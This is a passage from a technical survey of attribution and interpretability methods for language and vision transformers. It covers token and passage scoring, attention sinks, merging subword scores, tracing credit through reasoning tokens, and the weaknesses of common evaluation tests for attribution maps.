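
Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value. The result includes the effect of the feed-forward part of the layer, which ALTI leaves out. Both methods score a token zero if its value vector contributes nothing, however much attention it receives. Both trace contributions back to the input words by multiplying their matrices across layers, as rollout does, so they still assume that a position passes on its contents in fixed proportions.

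### Comparing the scores with ablation

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà deleted the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. On short film-review sentences with BERT, the average drop was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for Integrated Gradients and 0.074 for rollout. On longer Yelp reviews, the drops were 0.255, 0.111 and 0.076. But ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the network, so it cannot give separate maps for "positive" and "negative".

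The value-zeroing study used sentences in which it is known which word determines the correct answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for example, only "pictures" determines whether the missing verb is "do" or "does". Raw attention was worse than random scores at marking such cue words, while value zeroing marked them in every layer. The table shows the rank correlation of each method with blank-out on these sentences, after combining all layers.

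| Method | Pretrained BERT | BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (rollout) | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlations, but even these are weak. Rollout's correlation was 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model but is below zero here, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the model and the task.

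One result in the same study may reflect mixing between positions more than a flaw in the methods. When the researchers computed gradient times input at successive layers, it attributed less and less to the cue word, although the missing word's position held more and more information about singular and plural. They concluded that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. But once the missing word's position has absorbed the plural from "pictures", the model's answer may no longer depend on the hidden state at "pictures". The shift in attribution would then be correct, and the mistake would be to treat a hidden state as if it stood for the input word at its position.

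### Following the score back to the input

AttnLRP avoids that mistake because it traces the score all the way back to the embeddings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle behind relevance propagation, which is that contributions in each layer add up to the score of the predicted token. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the computation as

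$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde\nabla_x z$$

where $z$ is the score and $\widetilde\nabla$ is a gradient with modified rules for attention, normalization and activation functions. One backward pass gives scores for all the tokens, so it costs about as much as gradient times input.

Attribution scores can reach the right tokens and still disagree with ablation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies cases where LRP and leave-one-out disagree. Disagreement is likely when a prompt gives the same fact twice, because scores that add up to the output must credit at least one copy, even if deleting either one alone changes nothing.

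### The first token as a sink

In decoders, the most common attention sink is the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker. They argue that the sink limits mixing. Their bound on how strongly input token $i$ can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers adds up all the paths between them:

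$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Each $\bar\alpha$ combines the attention weights of one layer's heads with a term for the residual connection, and $C$ bounds how much a layer can magnify a change. Attention to the sink leaves less attention for the paths between words.

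To test this in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other positions. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. Removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input, which could account for part of the difference. In one head they examined, the marker had the shortest value vector of any token, as expected if attending to it is a no-op. The head attended to the marker by default, but when the previous token was an apostrophe, it switched sharply to that token.

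*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether sinks in language models are no-ops or store information that the model collects later. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token of a decoder has nothing earlier to attend to, so attention never updates it. That token therefore cannot store information from the rest of the prompt, unlike the background patches in DINOv2, which store information about the whole image. Attention to the first token may still be misleading.

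Ablation can mislead here too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes earlier work in which a model's predictions got far worse when the first few tokens dropped out of its memory, and recovered when the researchers kept four of them. Ablation would rank these tokens as vital, although they matter because they stabilise the attention.

Sinks can appear at other positions in other model designs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps. Their sinks move during generation and often fall on masks or white space, and they again have very short vectors.

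### The last piece of a word

Decoders often gather the meaning of a name or a long word at its last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from a single hidden vector in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At most positions, the probes could still recover the current and previous tokens after the early layers, but accuracy for both fell sharply at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars". The same happened at the end of ordinary words split by the tokenizer, such as "northeastern" ("n", "ort", "he", "astern" in Llama-2-7b).

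Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate pieces with a representation of the whole expression. If so, a hidden-state score on "astern" may belong to all four pieces. A linear probe can fail even when the information is still present, but the contrast with other tokens is hard to explain unless the model treats word endings in some special way. Feucht and colleagues had less success using erasure to find words automatically. In Llama-3-8b, at most 5% of the sequences they recovered were split words or named entities.

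### Blocking attention to a planted name

The clearest tests of where information sits put a fact in the prompt and block particular routes to it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* with Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer decoder. They put 100 famous names into five short prompts, such as one stating that Einstein is a friend and then asking for the friend's name. To block a route, they set the chosen attention weights to zero and left the others unchanged.

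When the position that produces the answer could attend to every word except the name, almost all the answers were wrong. The surrounding words could attend to the name in every layer, but they generally did not store it. In a separate test, the answer position could attend to the name only within a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers. The model produced the name with many of the windows in the second half of the network, but with none in the first half. So for this task, a hidden-state map from the middle of the network could still find the name at its own position.

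He and colleagues also stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, but let the answer position attend to it directly. Almost half the answers then referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, many answers were wrong because the answer position gave the name much less attention than before. Restoring that attention to its earlier level fixed almost all of these errors.

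A word can therefore affect the answer by directing attention, even if the word doesn't contain the answer. Attribution to the word "friend" would not be leakage here, because changing how that position is computed changes the output, but a reader could easily mistake the attribution for evidence about the name. Like DAVE, value zeroing and ALTI omit this kind of influence within a layer.

The experiments cover one model, short prompts and a task that requires exact copying. More information may move between positions in tasks that combine several facts.

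### Longer texts

Measurements on longer texts suggest that hidden states accumulate context up to a limit. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy, a measure of variety, of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B at positions from the 1st to the 1,024th token. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. This is consistent with deeper layers drawing on a longer stretch of text, but entropy does not show which tokens contributed.

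*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared the final state of an eight-layer decoder with blocks of hidden states from earlier in the text. The statistical dependence between them weakened with distance but did not disappear. Some of this dependence could arise without information moving between positions, because parts of the same text tend to share a subject.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) proposes a stricter way to measure how long a model's hidden states retain information about a prompt. It follows two different prompts with the same text, written independently of either, so any difference in the later hidden states must come from the prompts. If the continuations differed, the hidden states would differ too, even if the model retained nothing of the prompts.

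### Why no fixed kernel fits

In language models, as in the convolutional networks that Luo and colleagues studied, usually only some of the input that could influence a hidden position does so strongly. In BERT, nearby words contribute most on average.

Bilinear interpolation sends one eighth of a cell's total attribution to each neighbour along a row, whatever the picture shows. In a language model, the amount that moves depends on the words, so the parallel with interpolation does not help predict where the attribution goes. He and colleagues showed this dependence by adding a short description after each name and again blocking the answer position's direct access to the name. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" made correct answers noticeably more common, although most were still wrong. An incorrect profession did not help, and "a human" hardly did. The descriptions were in the same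 place, so distance cannot explain the difference.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) suggests that, more generally, common or vague words absorb more from their context because they carry little information of their own. The study finds that rarer and more specific words carry more information before any mixing, but the claim about absorption is a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, an average rule for each type of word would not show what a position had absorbed in a particular sentence. So an analyst cannot sharpen a hidden-state map with a standard filter and has to trace the computation for that input.

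### Scoring the hidden states themselves

Some analysts want to know which internal computations mattered, and for them a score at a hidden position is the goal. Matryoshka attribution, from Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learns such scores by intervention. It pairs each prompt with a counterfactual one that has a different answer. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$ of components to keep and gives component $H$, with score $s_H$, the weight

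$$\alpha_H=\sigma(s_H+c_k),\qquad \sum_H\alpha_H=k$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each component's activation becomes a blend of its normal value, with weight $\alpha_H$, and its value from the counterfactual prompt. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, one set of scores ranks the components for every budget.

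The method is closely related to older ones. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient in its first training step is a form of gradient times input, and that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients. Further training accounts for how components work together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether the selected components preserve a model's behaviour. On its hidden test set, a version of the method that scores connections between components reached 5.6, while the next best entry reached 1.95. This version also beat AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients on the public test set. The test examples are new, but the benchmark favours the method because training optimises nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures.

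The benchmark's scores can exceed 1 because a selected set of components can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts how often the set favors the right answer and gives more weight to small sets.

In some experiments, they scored each neuron separately at each token of the prompt. These scores would look like an ordinary attribution map if drawn over the text, but they don't show which input words the neurons respond to. A high score for a neuron at "cabinet" means that replacing its activation there would damage the answer. The neuron may be responding to "keys", and finding that out requires a second step, such as changing one input word at a time and recording how the neuron's activation changes.

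## From subword scores to words, passages and whole answers

Token scores from a language model have to be combined to score words, sentences or documents, and different ways of combining them can produce different rankings. The same problem arises with the output, since some answers run to thousands of tokens.

### Merging the pieces of a word

A single token's gradient score already combines the values across all dimensions of its embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways of combining them, the mean and the vector norm. For a token with the values (3, −3), the mean is 0 and the norm is 4.24. The mean and the sum always rank tokens in the same order because all embeddings in a model have the same number of dimensions. But they can rank words differently when subword scores are combined, because words vary in their number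 of subwords.

A tokenizer might split one word into three pieces with scores of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and keep another word as a single piece with a score of 0.25.

| Rule | Three-piece word | One-piece word | Both words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Vector norm | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The mean ranks the long word second, while the other rules rank it first. If these two words are the whole input and the method satisfies completeness, the output difference is 0.65, and only the sum rule gives word scores that add up to it. As with the cells of a coarse map, the sum gives a total, while the mean gives a density, in this case attribution per subword.

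The sum favours long units, which is a bigger problem for passages than for words. A 300-token paragraph with 0.01 per token totals 3, while a five-token sentence with 0.5 per token totals 2.5. The mean favours short units, since one decisive word hardly raises the average of a long paragraph.

The maximum depends on length too. If irrelevant pieces receive random scores from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is 0 for one piece, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The maximum also leaves out opposing evidence. For example, a word with pieces at 0.3 and −0.9 scores 0.3, although its sum is −0.6.

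Even the sum can depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP values of a word's pieces because this preserves additivity. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which give each part its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added to the input. If an output is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of one half. If the tokenizer splits one of the words into two pieces, and the output is 1 only when all three parts are present, each part has a value of one third. The split word's sum therefore rises from one half to two thirds, even though the total is still 1 and completeness holds.

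Researchers have not settled on one rule for combining subword scores. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the scores of a word's pieces, such as "ai", "lm" and "ents" in "ailments", before showing highlights to people. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) also suggests averaging, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. The choice sometimes matters little. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored whole examples within a prompt and found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum.

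### Does the split change the explanation?

There is little direct evidence on how tokenization affects attribution maps. A clean experiment would give a model the same string split in several ways, check that the prediction stayed the same and compare the resulting word scores.

*Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) comes closest to measuring how far a word's score moves when its split changes, but it only compares example maps. It applies Integrated Gradients to words with negative prefixes or suffixes, using three categories of split. The models could combine information from a word's pieces to make the right inference, and splits that kept the negative part intact did not help significantly. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) also relies on example heatmaps. With a tokenizer that follows Turkish word structure, the pieces that negate a word or change its part of speech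 stand out.

*The Query Channel* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect finer tokenization to affect methods that hide random sets of tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 possible subsets and twenty have more than a million, so a fixed number of trials covers a much smaller fraction of the subsets when the same text is split into more tokens. The paper proposes this as an extension of its work on images and does not test it on text.

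The most relevant experiment, in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), checked whether attribution scores agreed when the researchers changed details such as the type of input features. Agreement still never exceeded 0.6 after they combined fine-grained scores into word scores. Scores were much more reliable when they perturbed whole words from the start. This result favours choosing the unit before computing the scores, although agreement does not prove accuracy.

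*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a library that lets the analyst define words, phrases or sentences as the units of attribution. A tokenizer might split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and replacing only one of them would produce a non-word. Likewise, replacing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city would produce the name of a place that probably does not exist.

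Tests against human-marked evidence have not settled the matter either. *Learning to Explain* argues that scoring each word by its highest-scoring piece makes its comparison independent of how each method's tokenizer splits words. This does give every method word-level scores, but a word split into many pieces still has more chances of a high score.

### Scoring passages by removing them

Removing a whole sentence and measuring the effect avoids the need for a merging rule. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for many random sets of sentences. For each set, they compute the probability $f(v)$ that the model would still give its original response, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ remains and 0 if not. They then fit a linear model to the log-odds:

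$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution. The fitting procedure penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to zero. This is appropriate because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also saves computation. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

The ContextCite paper reports tests on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. When a malicious instruction was planted in the text, ContextCite gave it the highest score more than 95% of the time.

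A sentence score does not show which words in the sentence were responsible for the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry use the example of a football report in which one sentence mentions a 2-yard touchdown run and field goals of 21 and 25 yards. A model asked for the kicker's shortest field goal correctly answers 21. A high score for the sentence would not show whether the model had used the right number.

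Evidence inside a passage can also cancel out, as the two null-block pixels do in the four-pixel example, so removing a whole sentence may change nothing. Signed token scores can reveal both effects. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes such scores by multiplying the change in each token's embedding under masking by a slope passed back through the network. One could also run ContextCite on single tokens, but *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that this takes a lot of computation.

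### Learning which attention heads to trust

AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduces the cost by learning from ablations once and reusing the result. It gives each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a passage, for the output $Y$ is

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\;\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_{x\in s}a^{(\ell,h)}_{yx}$$

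where $a_{yx}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that head pays to token $x$ when the model generates token $y$. The formula averages over output tokens but sums over source tokens. A passage's score is therefore exactly the sum of its tokens' scores, so one set of results works at both resolutions. The sum may also favour long passages, because small amounts of attention to irrelevant tokens add up.

The researchers trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new example then took less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example with many ablations, both for tokens and for sentences, although it was trained only on tokens. A plain average over heads did much worse on Phi-3.5-mini.

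Attention in deep layers goes to positions that already contain information from several words. AT2's training partly accounts for this because its ablations hide a token from attention in every layer, so the measured effect includes the loss of any information other positions would have absorbed from it. Heads whose attention predicts that effect can get larger coefficients. But the coefficients are the same for every text, so they cannot show what a position absorbed in a particular sentence.

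### When several passages contain the same fact

Redundant passages are a problem for all these scores. Suppose a fact appears in $m$ places, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if any copy remains and 0 otherwise. With two or more copies, removing just one has no effect. In ContextCite's random ablations, each sentence stays with probability one half, and a copy changes the log-odds only when all the others are missing. Each copy's fitted weight before the penalty is therefore $4/2^{m-1}$.

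| Number of copies | Removing one copy | Linear fit, per copy | Linear fit, all copies | Shapley value, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

With two copies, the linear fit splits the credit between them. With four, half of the credit is lost, and the penalty on weights could remove more. Shapley values always add up to 4, but they take a lot of computation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) states that the exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents. It also acknowledges that treating documents as independent is unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

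*MaxShapley* (2025), which is about fairly crediting the sources that search engines use, measures attribution quality against full Shapley values. Equal sharing is awkward in that setting because a publisher that owns three of four identical pages would get three quarters of the credit.

Such copies are common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a report that gives a survey figure of 92% in two charts and two passages of text. They used the AI model Claude to find the places that independently establish each fact in two benchmarks, and human reviewers checked a sample. In a benchmark of long PDFs, 19.5% of the test questions they could assess relied on a fact that also appeared outside the official evidence. In a larger sample, the share was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides.

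The researchers then masked the evidence for questions with copies that each model had answered correctly. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Official evidence masked | All known copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

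Masking only the official evidence would wrongly suggest that most of these answers did not depend on the fact. The differences are large, even though the samples are small. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered more than half the questions with every known copy masked, perhaps because it already knew the answers or could infer them from the rest of the document.

When two passages contain the same fact, masking cannot show which one the model used. Whichever it was, the model may still give the answer when either passage is masked alone and fail only when both are masked. A method that follows the original computation, such as AttnLRP, might distinguish them.

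### Explaining several output tokens

Attributions can also be summed over output tokens. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so an additive attribution for the whole answer is the sum of the attributions for its tokens.

Analysts who compare alternative words face the same problem of length. A four-piece word whose pieces have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and an average per piece (the geometric mean) of 0.78. A one-piece alternative with a probability of 0.5 therefore ranks above it by total probability but below it by average. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a study of speech-to-text models, compares several such rules. Multiplying the probabilities worked about as well as a variant that also accounts for whether the word ends after its last piece.

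Some studies avoid the problem by explaining only the start of a word. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes attributions for the first piece of each target word. For "northeastern", this would explain only why Llama-2 produced the first piece, "n".

The later pieces have a different problem, because they are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Once the model has written "n", "ort" and "he", those three are likely to get much of the credit for the next piece. Similarly, when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning is likely to get much of the credit for the answer.

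### Credit that stops at the model's own words

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, used AttnLRP to explain Qwen3-8B's final answer on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. When it wrote out its reasoning, the reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to more than 90% as the reasoning grew longer.

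The ranking of the input tokens also got worse. Pan and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of the truly relevant input tokens that appear in the top 10% of the ranking, leaving out tokens the model generated. The recovery rate fell from 26% for direct answers to below 10% with reasoning, which is less than a random ranking would recover on average.

The answer depends on the reasoning tokens, so the credit they receive is not leakage. Each generated token re-enters the model as an input, and AttnLRP treats it as one. The model chose that token at an earlier step, so AttnLRP does not trace the choice back to the prompt.

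FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, adds that missing step. It first attributes the answer to everything before it. It then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the scores they have just received, and attributes them in turn. If $w_I^{(0)}$ and $w_I^{(1)}$ are the input tokens' scores from the two passes and $\rho_0$ is the share that the reasoning received in the first pass, the final scores are

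$$w_{\text{final}}=w_I^{(0)}+\rho_0\,w_I^{(1)}$$

For example, the first pass might assign 10% to the input and 90% to the reasoning, and the second might reassign 40% of the reasoning's share to the input. The input's total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The final map omits the other 54%, which is still on reasoning tokens. More passes would recover more of it, but the researchers found one extra pass sufficient and used it throughout.

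To make this affordable, FlashTrace handles all the target tokens at once. A source token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to target $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight and $v_j$ is the same for every target. Its contribution to a set of targets $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}v_j=v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

FlashTrace compares this vector with the sum of the targets' vectors, using the same measure of closeness as ALTI. For a 5,000-token target, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. On one reasoning dataset, a version that traced every token separately had a slightly better deletion score (0.116, against 0.128 for FlashTrace; lower is better) but took about 15 times as long. Adding vectors before measuring them may explain some of the difference in score, because opposite contributions can cancel. For example, a source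 that adds (1, 0) to one target and (−1, 0) to another scores zero.

FlashTrace's gains depend on the task. In tests where the model had to follow chains of variable assignments, FlashTrace recovered 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, while no other method recovered more than about 25%. On mathematics problems, its deletion score of 0.348 barely beat the next best, 0.354. When the model had to retrieve eight facts at once, FlashTrace recovered only 7.5% of the relevant tokens, less than a random ranking would. DeltaTrace has since beaten FlashTrace's recall in retrieval tasks by 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points.

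### Adding up every path

A single extra pass can miss evidence that reaches the answer through a longer chain of reasoning, and following only the strongest paths can miss evidence spread over many weak ones. For example, an image patch might influence ten reasoning tokens with strength 0.1 each, and each of these might influence the answer with strength 0.1. Every path then has a strength of 0.01, but together they add up to 0.1. A patch with one direct link of 0.05 would rank above the first patch if only the strongest path counted, but below it if all paths were added up.

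Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, count all of them in models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, builds a matrix $\hat W$ of direct influences between every pair of tokens and adds up paths of every length:

$$R=\gamma\hat W+\gamma^2\hat W^2+\gamma^3\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

$\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. The series is finite because each token can influence only later tokens. In one example, the relevant evidence was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th among 176 image patches, following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to 2nd.

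VTRACE also adjusts the balance between image and text, because existing methods give image patches lower scores than words. It masks all of the image, all of the text, and then both, and records the drops in the response's log-probability, $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's Shapley value is

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\,(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T)$$

If the drops are 2, 6 and 7, the image gets 1.5 and the text 5.5. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that the image and text totals have this ratio. Ablation thus sets the balance between image and text, and the finer method divides the credit within each.

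On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE had better insertion and deletion scores than seven other methods, including FlashTrace. Removing the indirect paths had the largest effect, lowering the average insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.470 (higher is better). Removing the image–text adjustment lowered it only to 0.602.

These scores are better suited to ranking tokens than to summing over a passage. A token's VTRACE score includes paths that merely pass through it, so when influence flows from one prompt word through a later one, both get credit. The sum over a passage can therefore count the same influence twice.

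*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) avoids this by making the influences on each generated unit add up to 1, so tracing the graph back divides a total credit of 1 among the parts of the prompt. The method improved faithfulness scores by up to 40% on average. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to whole turns of a conversation. With two attention-based scorers, tracing back through the assistant's earlier turns raised the share of true source turns found from 18% to 87% on one dataset.

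The deletion tests behind some of these results keep the model's original reasoning in place. Yuan, Wang and colleagues remove input tokens and compute the probability of each token in the original response, given the original tokens before it. If the reasoning already contains "the shortest was 21 yards", the final "21" stays likely even without the source sentence in the prompt. The probability drops earlier, where the model first wrote the number. The score for the whole response therefore reflects how much the source sentence mattered to the reasoning, but it does not show whether the model would reach a different answer if it reasoned again from the altered prompt.

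## What the standard tests of attribution maps can and cannot detect

Several common tests give good scores to attribution maps with large errors. A benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026 gives clear examples for images. The team ran 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks (ResNet50, a plain vision transformer and six newer designs), using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Six of the methods use gradients, two are Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, and three alter the input. The remaining two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, ran only on the plain transformer. Before scoring each map, the team took absolute values and rescaled them from 0 to 1.

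### Perfect scores in the pointing game

The benchmark's version of the pointing game used the object's bounding box as the target. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. The table shows both scores for Grad-CAM.

| Network | Highest point inside the box | Attribution inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (plain transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 |
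| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM has a perfect score in the pointing game, yet almost half of its attribution lies outside the object. The boxes around the objects covered 59% of the image on average, so random points scored 0.61. Most of the objects were also near the middle of the image, so choosing the centre every time would probably score much higher, which makes 0.61 too low a baseline.

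None of the six methods scored against the outlines exceeded 0.60. The ranking also changed. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

Upsampling can explain only part of the attribution outside the outline. The average outline had the area of a square 95 pixels wide, which is about three cells wide on a 7×7 map. If an object exactly filled a 3×3 block of cells and the coarse map were uniform over that block, bilinear upsampling would leave $(11/12)^2$, or 84%, of the attribution on the object. Real outlines are irregular, so many cells cover both object and background, which lowers this share, but the gap between 84% and 51% is large.

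The 7×7 grid also leaves visible square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps for Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. Of the three, only Swin-B computes attention within shifting windows, so such windows are not needed to produce the blocks. Grad-CAM++ maps show the same blocks because the method enlarges the same grid. The pointing game cannot detect the blocks because the highest point stays in the hottest cell.

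### Heat outside the outline

Grad-CAM did worst on the two EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention, a substitute for standard attention that takes less computation. Its maps often highlighted the corners and background. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. In a check on 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied only about half as much between positions as Swin-B's. Resolution was not the cause, because both networks have a final grid of 7×7.

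A map with a low outline score could still be right about the final feature grid. If a corner position holds information about a bird in the middle of the picture, as high-norm tokens in DINOv2 can, a high Grad-CAM score there may be correct. The error would then come from drawing that score over the corner of the photograph. The outline score can't distinguish this error from an incorrect score on the grid.

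When an attribution map highlights the background, a localization test cannot show whether the map is wrong or the network really uses the background, as a classifier does when it recognises a car by the road. This is true of every localization test, however precise the outline, because people draw outlines around objects without knowing what the model used.

The benchmark gives good reason to test a method on the network where it will be used. The rank correlation of the methods' pointing-game scores between pairs of networks averaged only 0.35. But the networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the differences may reflect size as well as design.

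### Stable maps and sparse maps

Stability tests measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that a map that is the same for every image gets a perfect score. Attention rollout came close to producing such a map in the 2026 benchmark. It was the most stable method on the plain transformer, but its maps were nearly flat and its pointing-game score of 0.64 was barely better than chance.

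A few extreme scores can also distort an average. Grad-CAM++ had an average instability of 17.2 on the plain transformer, compared with 0.19 on ResNet50. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the median for the transformer was 2.0, but one image scored 523. They attribute the extreme values to a division in the Grad-CAM++ formula, whose denominator can come close to zero.

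Sparseness tests give higher scores to maps that concentrate their attribution in a small area. The benchmark showed large differences between methods, but Nishankar and colleagues warn that these differences partly reflect resolution. A method that scores large regions or 7×7 cells can look more selective than one that scores every pixel simply because its map is coarser.

### A faithfulness test that measured mostly noise

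Faithfulness correlation, like μFidelity, compares the total attribution of random sets of pixels with the effect of hiding them. In the benchmark, each set had 224 pixels and each map was tested in 20 trials. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085. A statistical test found no evidence that any method consistently ranked above the others across the eight networks (p = 0.57).

The settings probably explain much of this. With 20 trials, correlations between unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, and the benchmark's scores for single images varied by almost exactly that much. The hidden pixels made up only 0.4% of the image. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels loses very little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they remove whole squares instead.

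Averaging over 1,000 images should reduce the noise to about 0.007, so an average of 0.085 may reflect a real effect on one network. But different methods did well on different networks, so the result gives no basis for choosing a method. It does not show that all the methods are equally faithful.

### What replaces the removed pixels

Deletion and insertion tests have to fill the missing pixels with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 kinds of fill, including zeros, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill.

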